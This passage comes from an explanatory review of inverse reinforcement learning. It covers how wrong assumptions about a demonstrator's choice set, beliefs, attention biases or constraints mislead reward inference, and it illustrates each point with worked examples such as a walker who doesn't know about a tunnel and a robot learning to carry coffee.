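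Freedman and colleagues say that the worst inferences happen when the demonstration is the worst option in the learner's set. They say this can happen only in B3, because in B2 the learner's set includes everything the demonstrator rejected, and those options are worse than the demonstration. As they note, this argument requires the demonstrator to have considered more than one option. Their opening example, the peanut shopper, is a B2 error, but she considered only one option. Her packet is therefore the worst in the robot's set, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants, which is the kind of outcome they attribute to B3.

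### When the errors cancel

The average regrets in A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Independent random draws would be very unlikely to produce this, so the runs in the two classes presumably used the same pairs of sets, with the two sets in each pair swapped. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, errors of this kind have an expected regret of exactly zero.

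The theorem has two main conditions. When choice sets X and Y come up as a pair, it must be as likely that the demonstrator has X and the learner assumes Y as the other way round. The demonstrator must also make the same choice, c, from either set. Now let R(X, c) be the true reward the learner earns if it interprets c using the set X and then acts on what it inferred. If the demonstrator has X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is

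R(X, c) − R(Y, c).

If they swap sets, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), the same number with the opposite sign. The two arrangements are equally likely, so the two regrets cancel on average.

For example, suppose the scenery-loving walker knows only the path and the road, but the learner assumes the walker knows all three routes. The learner's belief in Scenery reaches 0.85, whereas it would have stayed at 0.50 with the correct set. If instead the walker knows all three routes and the learner has never heard of the tunnel, the learner's belief stays at 0.50 when it should have reached 0.85, so this learner loses the same information that the first one gained by luck.

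The result does not show that errors about choice sets are harmless. It does not establish the effect for any particular pair of sets, and regret in A1 and A2 varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.49. There is also little reason to expect real errors to be symmetric, since a learner with a complete map will often include routes that a person overlooked but should much more rarely omit routes the person considered.

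The theorem also excludes the cases that matter most here. It applies only when the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set, but the peanut shopper would have switched packets if she had seen the cheap one, and the hurried walker would have taken the tunnel. In B2 and B3, a demonstrator choosing from the learner's set would always choose differently.

### Should a designer assume a large choice set?

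Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a large C_R. This makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely, and they found that A2 tends to help. The evidence that A2 helps is weak, since its average regret of −0.04 is well within one standard error of zero. The case for avoiding B3 is stronger. A larger C_R is more likely to include the options that the demonstrator actually rejected, such as the route with 4 squares of lava.

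But their own test of a realistic human bias counts against the advice. In a fifth gridworld, the demonstrator only considers trajectories that end at the goal, because people often use "goal" to mean the place where something ends. To the learner, the goal is one of several things that affect the reward. The learner's choice set contains one extra trajectory, which avoids the lava entirely but doesn't end at the goal. The demonstrator doesn't consider it, and takes a long route through lava to the goal.

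The learner assumes that the demonstrator considered the lava-free trajectory and rejected it. Because the weight on the goal is fixed, the learner can't attribute the rejection to a very valuable goal and has to change its estimates for lava and time instead. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average. This is a single constructed case, but a larger set could not have prevented the error, because the learner's set already contained everything the demonstrator had considered. The one extra option in the learner's set caused the error.

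Enlarging the set can also make the learner's inference worse, if it adds enough options that are better than the demonstration. In the small lava example, the learner's belief that the demonstrator dislikes lava was 0.50 when its set had routes with 2, 3 and 4 lava squares. Adding routes with 1 square and with none lowers that belief to 0.12. This is lower than the 0.27 in the B3 case, even though the set still includes the route with 4 squares, which is worse than the demonstration.

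Economists reached a similar conclusion about the logit model. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* that adding options people didn't have biases the estimates of what they like. The size of the bias depends on the probability that someone choosing from the larger set would pick an option that people really had. For the walker, this was the probability of not taking the tunnel. Better added options lower this probability and are likely to make the bias larger.

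In simulations, 1,000 people each made ten choices from up to five options. The true strength of their response to a product's quality was 2. When 10% of people were missing one random option and the analyst assumed that everyone had all five, the average estimate was 1.78. When half of the people were missing one, it was 1.28. The estimate was about as low, at 1.26, when only 10% of people were missing an option but that option was by far their favourite.

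### The opposite advice

In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend assuming a choice set that is too small. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough, so even their best attempt spills at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that compares that attempt with every possible trajectory finds many that spill less, and infers that the person wants to spill coffee.

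They prove that, with a perfectly rational demonstrator, a learner whose set of options is too large can become certain of the wrong reward function. If the set is too small, at worst the learner learns nothing. This happens when the set contains only the demonstration, which is then the best option under every reward function.

Freedman and colleagues' classification supports this argument. If the learner's set lies entirely inside the demonstrator's, the only possible error is A1, which had an average regret of just 0.04. With a larger set, the error may be A2 or B2, depending on whether the demonstrator overlooked something better. But it is hard to ensure that a small set lies inside the demonstrator's. For example, a small set that includes one good option the demonstrator never considered and leaves out the options the demonstrator rejected is a case of B3.

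The two papers also report different results about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a learner with too large a set of options becomes overconfident, and their simulations show the same effect. Freedman and colleagues found that such learners tended to be less confident than a learner with the right set, in both A2 and B2. Both results can be correct, because the proof assumes perfect choice, where an extra option can only rule reward functions out. At a finite β, an extra option can also make the learner less sure. For example, if the walker's map gains a canal route that is as scenic as the path but as slow as the main road, the learner's belief in Scenery falls from 0.85 to 0.78, since a scenery lover might just as well have taken the canal. Freedman and colleagues' regret table for A1 may also contain a sign error, since it lists a first quartile of 0.166 and a third quartile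 of 0, and a first quartile can't be larger than the third.

Jonnavittula and Losey build a small set of variants from the person's own demonstrations. They do this by adding small random deformations, using fewer joystick inputs, and holding the inputs more constant. The learner compares the demonstrations only with these variants. In the coffee example, the variants spill even more than the person did, so the learner infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

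Choosing the set this way can determine the answer in advance. If somebody did want to pour out three quarters of the coffee, clumsier variants might still spill more, and the learner would again infer that the person wanted the cup upright. On a related problem in economics, Guevara (2022) points out in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* that estimating preferences from part of the true choice set generally requires a correction for how the analyst selected that part. The correction cancels out in special cases, such as when the analyst takes the chosen option and adds others from the true set at random.

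*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies a related setting, in which a robot copies actions instead of inferring a reward function. Its method assumes that a person's intended action is near the one they demonstrated, and it worked best when the range of possible actions was neither very small nor very large.

### Evidence from people

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets aren't a realistic model of people, and that they need to test their conclusions in more complex environments. Their learner also had only two unknown weights and a prior that always included the true reward function, advantages that real learners usually lack. The problem remained open in 2024, when Freedman, in a talk at Stanford, listed wrong assumptions about choice sets among the problems with RLHF, according to CHAI's summary, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher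 Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024).

Jonnavittula and Losey tested their method with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-jointed robot arm. The students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker while the software added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee with an arm that tilted whenever it moved across the table. Each gave three to five demonstrations per task. The learner with the small choice set estimated the true reward weights more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything. Its behaviour also had lower regret, and the students rated it higher.

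This supports small sets when the demonstrator can't do what they want. But the experiment guaranteed that condition, since each task had a feature that stopped people from demonstrating the motion they intended. A learner that assumed a full choice set would therefore always include better options that nobody could have demonstrated. The study doesn't show how the small set would compare when people can demonstrate a task well. It also tested physical limits rather than attention, because the students knew what they wanted the arm to do. One simulation is closer to the shopper's situation. Its demonstrator steers around lava but can see only a short distance ahead, and the method recovered the true reward function there too.

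Shopping records offer evidence about which options shoppers considered. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, studied 47,509 American households that often bought breakfast cereal. They used three consecutive purchases per household to estimate that about 40% considered all five brand groups and about 16% considered just one. General Mills appears to be the favourite in four of the five largest markets if you assume that every household considered all five groups, but it is the favourite in only one once the estimates allow for households that considered fewer.

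The closest real parallel to the flashy packet is a study of chocolate advertising. Advertising can make people like a chocolate bar more, but it can also just make them notice it, and an analyst who assumes they noticed every bar will count both effects as liking. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, estimated how much a substantial increase in advertising (one standard deviation) adds to the value people place on a bar. The estimate was 52.5 pence when they assumed that shoppers considered every product, but 25.9 pence when they built each shopper's choice set from what that person had bought in the previous year. The average bar cost 58 pence.

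## Drivers and walkers with a mistaken picture of the world

The peanut shopper missed a packet on the shelf. People can also know about every option and still pass over the best one, because they are wrong about what it leads to or can't resist something on the way. Most IRL methods don't allow for this, because they assume the demonstrator's beliefs about the world are correct. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a strong assumption.

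### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. Their agents cross a small grid for lunch at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. One agent, Alice, starts along the shortest path to the cafe but goes into the second doughnut branch on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the first branch, which was closer, and if she had wanted the cafe all along, she would have kept walking.

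Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. Under this model, an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and lunch at the cafe is worth 24. When the doughnut branch is 4 steps away and the cafe is 7, the doughnut counts for 10/5 = 2 and the cafe for 24/8 = 3, so Alice heads for the cafe. Three steps later, the doughnut counts for 10/2 = 5 and the cafe for 24/5 = 4.8, so she goes into the doughnut branch.

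Alice is "Naive", meaning she expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is "Sophisticated". She foresees that she would give in, so she avoids the doughnuts by taking a longer route to the cafe.

The learner applies Bayes' rule to every combination of what the agent might like, which places she might think are open, how impatient or noisy she might be, and whether she is Naive or Sophisticated. Its conclusions about these depend on one another. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

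In another example, two of the three observed trips end at the doughnut shop and one ends at the cafe. A learner that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The model by Evans and colleagues assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, because the cafe trip was the same detour that Beth took.

Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgements of 50 people, 27 of whom (54%) also thought that the agent preferred the cafe. The paper's 95% margin is 7 points, but 7 points is one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers, so the result is compatible with an even split.

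Their other experiments tested how people explain the walks. They told 120 people that the agent knew the facts, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. These people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who had no information about what the agent knew, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One wrote of Alice's walk that the agent "did not know there was a closer location". For both walks, the three most common explanations were also the three that the model scored highest.

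So people readily consider that somebody may not know about an option, a possibility that a standard learner rules out from the start. This doesn't show that their guesses are accurate, since the agents were invented and the judges saw only a few walks. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Adding ignorance to the list of unknowns

The same method changes what a learner concludes about the hurried walker. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that the walker has heard of the tunnel, whatever their reward function. As before, the scenic path has probability 0.114 under Speed and 0.665 under Scenery if they have, and 0.731 under both if they haven't. After a number of identical walks along the path, belief in Scenery is:

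| Walks observed | Learner assumes the walker knows the tunnel | Learner is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.64 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 0.58 |

The unsure learner's belief eventually drifts back towards 0.50, because even a scenery lover who knew about the tunnel would take the scenic path slightly less often than someone who didn't. A long unbroken run of scenic walks is therefore evidence that the walker doesn't know about the tunnel. The learner avoids a confident mistake, but it never discovers that the walker is in a hurry, because it can't infer this from the two routes the walker knows and would need to see the walker somewhere else.

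*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where seeing someone in several places does help. A woman wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can only reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that any buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. In simulations on three maps, she went to the bakery on the only map where she could reach it without a shortcut, and to the restaurant on the other two. A learner that inferred only rewards became confident that she preferred the restaurant. A learner that also inferred whether she knew about the shortcuts got her preference right. Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the second learner's.

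They also give an upper limit on how much value a learner can lose by ignoring such mistakes:

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × D.

Here γ is the discount rate, R_max is the largest reward in absolute size, and D is the largest gap between the real and the believed outcome probabilities of any action. The limit is informative when beliefs are slightly off. But for someone who is sure that an open door is locked, D is 2, its maximum, and for any γ above 0.5 the limit is larger than the worst possible loss.

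### Pressing the wrong button

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who are wrong about what their own actions do. The person first performs tasks whose goals are given to the learner, and the learner searches for beliefs that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. It then holds those beliefs fixed while it infers rewards on new tasks.

One known task usually isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions will do. If the learner has only seen someone heading for a single target, it can explain every action by supposing that they think all buttons lead straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that some real action could produce each outcome the person expects. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that also relied on a known goal. It recovered the players'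 beliefs about where to serve by assuming, reasonably, that a server wants to win the game.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a grid of 49 squares with a simulated user who had mixed up the four direction buttons. Maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn accurate rewards when it assumed that the user understood the buttons, but succeeded when it used the beliefs estimated in the first stage. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance, but much worse than the two-stage method. Evans and colleagues, and Rane and colleagues, succeeded in inferring both together, but with far fewer candidate beliefs to choose from. A later section covers the general limits on separating mistakes from preferences.

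Twelve people also played *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The belief that best explained their play was that the game ran more slowly than it really did. For each key press, software then calculated where the player would expect the craft to go in the slower game, and took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

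This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower. The assisted craft flew 30% more slowly on average, which probably makes landing easier whatever the player believes. The study didn't infer the players' rewards, so the evidence that this method recovers rewards from mistaken people comes only from the simulation.

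### How a driver comes to ignore ice

A driver on a busy road can't attend to everything. In a model called value-guided construal, the driver chooses what to include in a simplified picture of the scene. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) reports that the model's preregistered predictions helped explain which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could recall.

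Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add personal biases to this model and then run it backwards, from behaviour to biases. A picture C is a subset of the objects in the scene. The driver picks one at the start of a trip, with probability proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C)).

V(C) is how useful the picture is, measured by the real expected reward of a driver who plans with it. |C| is the number of objects in the picture, which stands for mental effort. H(C) is the bias, which adds a weight λ for each object of a given type, so a negative λ for ice describes a driver who tends to leave ice out. Once the driver has a picture, they follow the best plan for the world it depicts.

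Banerjee and colleagues first use a small grid called DrivingWorld. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on it slips sideways with probability 0.4.

If two pictures differ only in whether they include one patch of ice, and including it would improve the driver's real results by g points, the odds of including it are exp(g − 1 + λ). With a bias of λ = −10, the driver usually includes the patch only if g is above 11. The driver would therefore usually leave out ice between two cones, where a 0.4 chance of losing 10 points is an expected loss of only 4. The driver would include ice next to a parked car, because even a 0.2 chance of slipping into the car is an expected loss of about 40 points, with 100 lost for the crash and another 100 for not reaching the goal. At λ = −100,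 the driver would leave out that patch too. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a scene containing two patches. The driver with the weaker bias crosses the first and avoids the second, while the driver with the stronger bias crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

This driver can see every lane but is wrong about what will happen in one of them, so a safe detour looks to the driver like a waste of time. A standard learner would treat crossing the ice as a sign that the driver didn't mind slipping, or liked ice.

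The model still uses the Boltzmann formula, but the denominator now sums over pictures of the world instead of routes. The probability that a driver ignores the ice still depends on exactly how much worse off ignoring it would leave them, so the model fits drivers who have learned what they can usually ignore without much harm. It can represent complete ignorance only with a λ so negative that the harm no longer affects the probability.

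### Ordinary IRL on a hundred icy trips

A wrong model of the driver might be harmless if some reward function still reproduced the driver's behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 100 trajectories from a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice (λ = −10) and to notice cones (λ = 10). They made the task easy for the IRL method by giving it the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars. The method then fitted a discount rate, a bonus for driving on ice between cones, and two kinds of random noise.

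The fitted policy was much noisier than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver crossed the two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

A bonus can give the modelled driver a reason to cross ice, but that driver still plans for the ice being slippery, whereas the original driver planned as if the car would go straight. The bonus would also mislead a learner on other roads. The driver's true reward for ice is zero, but a learner acting on a positive bonus would steer towards ice.

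Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scenario in which IRL would fail, so this result does not show that failure is common. Their IRL method was also fairly restricted, and one with a separate bonus for each patch could presumably have matched the crossings better. Their own method fitted the data best, but it had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of driver that had generated the data.

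### Which biases can be recovered

To test how well their method recovers biases, they simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenes. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did poorly on parked cars.

This follows from the odds formula. If ignoring a parked car would lower the driver's score by 200 points, a driver with a weight of −50 still includes it with odds of exp(149), so drivers at −50 and 50 behave identically. If the car is out of the way, the driver does the same thing whether or not they notice it. Only objects with intermediate stakes reveal much about the bias. This is a problem for safety, because the biases with the worst potential consequences are hard to see in ordinary driving, and a driver with an even stronger bias would reveal it by crashing.

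The second test used ten scenes that Banerjee and colleagues selected from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They chose scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merging onto a highway or giving way. They let a driving policy trained in a simulator control one car, and hid parts of the scene from the policy to imitate limited attention. In one highway scene, the policy drove almost normally when it could see only the vehicle ahead. When it could see only a vehicle behind, it drove straight toward its destination and crashed.

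One test used 215 simulated drivers who differed in how much attention they gave a vehicle depending on its position, its heading and whether it was approaching. The method recovered these biases reliably from 80 trajectories per driver, about 12 minutes of driving, and the error had levelled off by then. But every driver noticed exactly one other vehicle, so their pictures of the world were all equally complex and the trade-off between usefulness and effort had no effect. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the simulated driver.

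So far, nobody has shown that the method works on real people's driving. The traffic was real, but the drivers were simulated, each with one fixed picture of the world per trip and biases from a list the researchers wrote. Banerjee and colleagues also assumed that the rewards were known, whereas a reward learner has to infer them. One option would be to follow Reddy and colleagues and measure someone's attention on trips with a known purpose before inferring rewards from other trips.

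### A demonstrator who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* covers demonstrators who, unlike those above, change their minds about the world. For example, a recommendation system might record the choices of someone who samples several film genres before settling on thrillers.

The paper's first model is a no-regret demonstrator, whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero over time. The learner can identify good actions by assuming that the demonstrator's latest choice is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss is at most one more than the upper limit on the demonstrator's total loss. But the learner can't, in general, recover anything else. The proof uses a demonstrator who always takes the first option. This behaviour fits perfectly whether only that option has any reward or all the options are equally good, so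 watching for longer doesn't help the learner tell which is true.

The second demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with respect to its estimates of the rewards, which converge on the true values. The learner can recover the whole reward function, up to an added constant, by counting choices. It estimates the difference in reward between two options by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their counts and dividing by β.

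Suppose the hurried walker discovers the tunnel after 30 days. With β = 1, they would take the tunnel about 84 times in the next 100 days and the path about 12 times. From those 100 days alone, the learner would estimate that the tunnel is better by ln(84/12) = 1.95, close to the true difference of 2. But the walker also took the path about 22 times before the discovery, and including those walks lowers the estimate to ln(84/34) = 0.90. The effect of the early walks fades slowly, and after the walker has known about the tunnel for 1,000 days, the estimate would be 1.83.

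Before the first trip through the tunnel, its count is zero, so the formula gives it a reward of minus infinity. The guarantee therefore applies only after the demonstrator has taken every option at least once.

Both models assume that people eventually find the better options, so the results don't cover people who never do. For example, a hurried walker who never hears of the tunnel loses 2 points every day, so their average shortfall doesn't shrink and the estimate of the tunnel's reward never improves.

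### Mistakes that reveal more than good planning

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a perfectly rational demonstrator isn't always ideal. Rational people with different aims often do the same thing, and then an observer can't tell from their behaviour which aim they have.

Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care a lot about speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if they care little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot. Chan and colleagues measured how much a learner with the correct model of each driver found out about which of four possible reward functions the driver had. Identifying the right one would provide ln 4 = 1.39 units of information. The learner gained 0.696 from the driver who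 planned three steps ahead, about as much as from ruling out two of the four, and 0.004 from the driver who planned seven steps ahead.

They also prove that in some cases a Boltzmann-rational person eventually reveals everything while a perfectly rational one reveals nothing. Suppose one route is better than another by either 1 unit or 3. A perfectly rational person always takes the better route. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% if it is 3, so a learner can tell the cases apart by counting choices.

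The benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person goes to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one, which is the same mistake as in the tunnel example. In their random test environments, treating biased people as merely noisy often gave worse results than keeping the prior. In many cases, modelling the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was still better than assuming noise. All of these people were simulated, partly because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function.

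When a demonstrator doesn't consider an option, the demonstration can reveal either less or more about what they want. Choosing between the path and the tunnel would have shown whether a walker cared about speed or scenery. If the walker didn't know about the tunnel, that information is lost, and a correct model of what they knew can only stop the learner from drawing a false conclusion. But suppose the town also had a free tram that was better than any walk for both kinds of walker. Everyone who knew about the tram would take it, so the learner couldn't tell them apart. Someone who hadn't heard of it would have to choose between the path and the tunnel, and a learner that knew this could tell whether they cared about speed or scenery.

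## Demonstrators who were not free to do otherwise, or who acted in one setting only

A walker may know about the tunnel and want to take it, but use the scenic path because a gate keeps pedestrians out of the tunnel. If the gate isn't on the learner's map, the calculation is the same as before, and the learner's belief in Scenery rises from 0.50 to 0.85, even though the walker took the path only because of the gate.

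A better learner would allow for constraints, which are rules or physical limits that remove options. But one walk can't show whether there is a constraint. If the tunnel is closed, the walker is likely to take the scenic path whatever they want. If the tunnel is open, a walker who loves scenery is almost as likely to take it. Only the combination of an open tunnel and a hurried walker makes that choice unlikely. To choose among the other three combinations, the learner needs prior knowledge, and most methods for learning constraints assume that it knows the reward function.

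### Removing an option instead of lowering its reward

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a general model of the task and looks for the constraints that best explain the demonstrations. In one example, a general model of cars includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A speed limit keeps one particular car to 100 km/h, and its engine keeps it to 4 m/s². The method treats both limits as constraints and doesn't distinguish between them. A constraint can rule out a state (such as a cell on a map), an action (such as a diagonal step) or a feature (such as driving on grass).

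For N demonstrations and a set of constraints K that they all obey, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | K) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(K)^N.

The product runs over the demonstrations, R(ξ) is the known reward of trajectory ξ (with β absorbed into it), and Z(K) is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that K allows. If any demonstration breaks K, the likelihood is zero.

Since the reward is fixed, adding a constraint leaves the numerator unchanged and removes terms from the denominator, which makes the demonstrations more probable. Ordinary IRL explains an unused option by lowering its reward, while this method keeps the reward and removes the option from the choice set.

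Avoiding a cell is strong evidence of a constraint only if the learner's model predicted that demonstrators would go there. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of trajectories will pass through a cell, but 20 demonstrations all avoid it. Ruling out the cell leaves 70% of the probability, so each demonstration becomes 1/0.7 times as likely, and all 20 together become (1/0.7)^20, or about 1,250, times as likely. If the model had predicted that only 2% of trajectories would use the cell, the factor would be about 1.5.

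Taken literally, the formula favours banning everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time. For each state, action and feature, their algorithm calculates the probability that a trajectory will include it at least once. It bans the most probable one that appears in no demonstration, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. This greedy search may miss the best combination of constraints. However, they prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and that any number of them remove at least 63% as much as the best set of that size.

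The algorithm stops when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. Banning something with predicted probability p improves the measured match by −ln(1 − p). With the paper's threshold of 0.1, a new constraint must therefore remove more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability. This test doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so a single demonstration that happens to miss a cell with high predicted probability can produce a constraint as easily as a hundred that miss it.

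### Sixteen people and an obstacle on the floor

In the first experiment, simulated agents crossed a 9×9 grid by short routes. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found several of the true constraints. It missed a ban on diagonal steps up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely take such a step even if it were allowed. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

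For the second experiment, Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into one-foot squares. They had already used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward function from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. With that reward fixed, the algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, although it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly ruled out three others.

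This result depended on the walks across the empty floor, which showed what people did when nothing was in the way. That made it reasonable to attribute the change to an obstacle rather than a new preference. Few demonstrations come with such a baseline. Without one, the designer has to supply a reward, and anything it leaves out can lead the learner to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. For example, if the designer assumes that every walker is in a hurry, 84% of them should take the tunnel. A single walk by someone who takes another route for the scenery is then 6.4 times as likely if the learner marks the tunnel as closed.

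The same thing happens if the walker is in a hurry but has never heard of the tunnel. The learner gets the walker's aim right but wrongly concludes that the tunnel is closed. A navigation assistant that relied on this conclusion would still keep the walker out of the tunnel. To act well, the assistant would need to know why the option was missing. A speed limit also applies to the next driver, a weak engine limits only one car, and a walker who hasn't heard of a tunnel can use it once somebody mentions it.

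The method also can't learn a constraint unless every demonstration obeys it. A single speeding driver in the dataset prevents it from learning the speed limit. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax the requirement that every demonstration comply.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning since then

A robot arm has too many possible states to check one by one. Later methods, starting with *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), therefore train a neural network to estimate which states are allowed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The software trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can, bans the states that the agent visits but the demonstrators don't, and trains the agent again, repeating these steps until the agent behaves like the demonstrators. *Learning Neural Control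 Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the banning step as training a classifier to tell the agent's states from the demonstrators'.

Letting an agent find out what is forbidden by doing it is a bad idea outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that even the main method that learns only from recordings needs some recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint. Their method uses only safe demonstrations. It learns a model of how the robot moves from them, then uses the model to generate trajectories close to the demonstrations but with higher rewards. It treats these trajectories as evidence of what is forbidden, since an expert who was free to do better would have done so. It also looks for constraints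 that could balance the pull of the reward at the points where the expert stopped. In simulated robot control tasks, the method needed less data than earlier methods that learn from recordings, and the constraints it learned led to safer behaviour.

This is still an inference from options not taken, but limiting it to nearby trajectories probably makes it safer. Someone who drives at exactly 100 km/h has very likely thought about driving at 105. A driver on the scenic path may never have considered the tunnel, because it isn't a small variation on that path.

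Other methods drop the assumption that the learner knows the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrators into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. Differences in the groups' aims help reveal these constraints. If commuters and sightseers both avoid a street that would suit either group, a closed street is a simpler explanation than two separate dislikes.

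*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not need to infer anything from the options demonstrators avoided. If several safe demonstrators each keep their average use of a risky area within a limit, any random mixture of their behaviour does too. The method plans only within what such mixtures allow. In gridworlds that limited visits to certain cells, it kept violations low even after the researchers changed the goals. However, it may reject a safe option because the demonstrations don't cover it.

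Even a correctly inferred constraint may be specific to one setting. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods learn the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures. Suppose a car is moving towards a wall at 20 m/s. If its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², a careful driver starts braking at least 40 metres away, and the learner will treat anything closer at that speed as forbidden. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 25 metres. The constraint learned from the first car would make the second too cautious, and one learned from the second would let the first crash.

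### A ban or a high price

The learner may also be unable to tell a hard constraint from a large penalty. Take the cell that 30% of trajectories should have passed through, and suppose entering it reduces the reward by five units instead of being impossible. The expected share of trajectories through the cell drops to 0.3%, so twenty demonstrations that all avoid it are only 1.06 times as likely under a ban as under the penalty.

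A penalty and a ban can both explain the same demonstration, but they lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an unsafe path earns a reward of 2 and a safe path earns 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe path explains this. In a new setting, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The unsafe path is now worth more even after the penalty, which reduces it to 1, so an agent that had learned the penalty would take it, while an agent that had learned a ban would not.

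Yue and colleagues prove that a learned constraint carries over to any forbidden action that the two settings share, while changes in rewards or in how the world responds can outweigh a learned penalty. Penalties are easier to learn, though. The upper limit on the data needed is roughly 1/(1 − γ)² times as high for constraints, which is 100 times when the discount rate γ is 0.9. When they raised the reward at the goal and made movement less predictable in four gridworlds, the learned penalties led to unsafe behaviour but the learned constraints didn't.

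The demonstrators in those gridworlds were obeying bans, so the test favoured constraints. If they had only mildly disliked an area, a learned ban would keep the agent out of it however much it could gain by entering. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also argues for modelling safety separately from reward, because this helps learned rewards transfer to new tasks. But a designer who does this still needs to know which of the demonstrator's habits are bans. To find out, the learner would have to see the demonstrator in a setting where breaking the supposed rule would bring a much larger reward.

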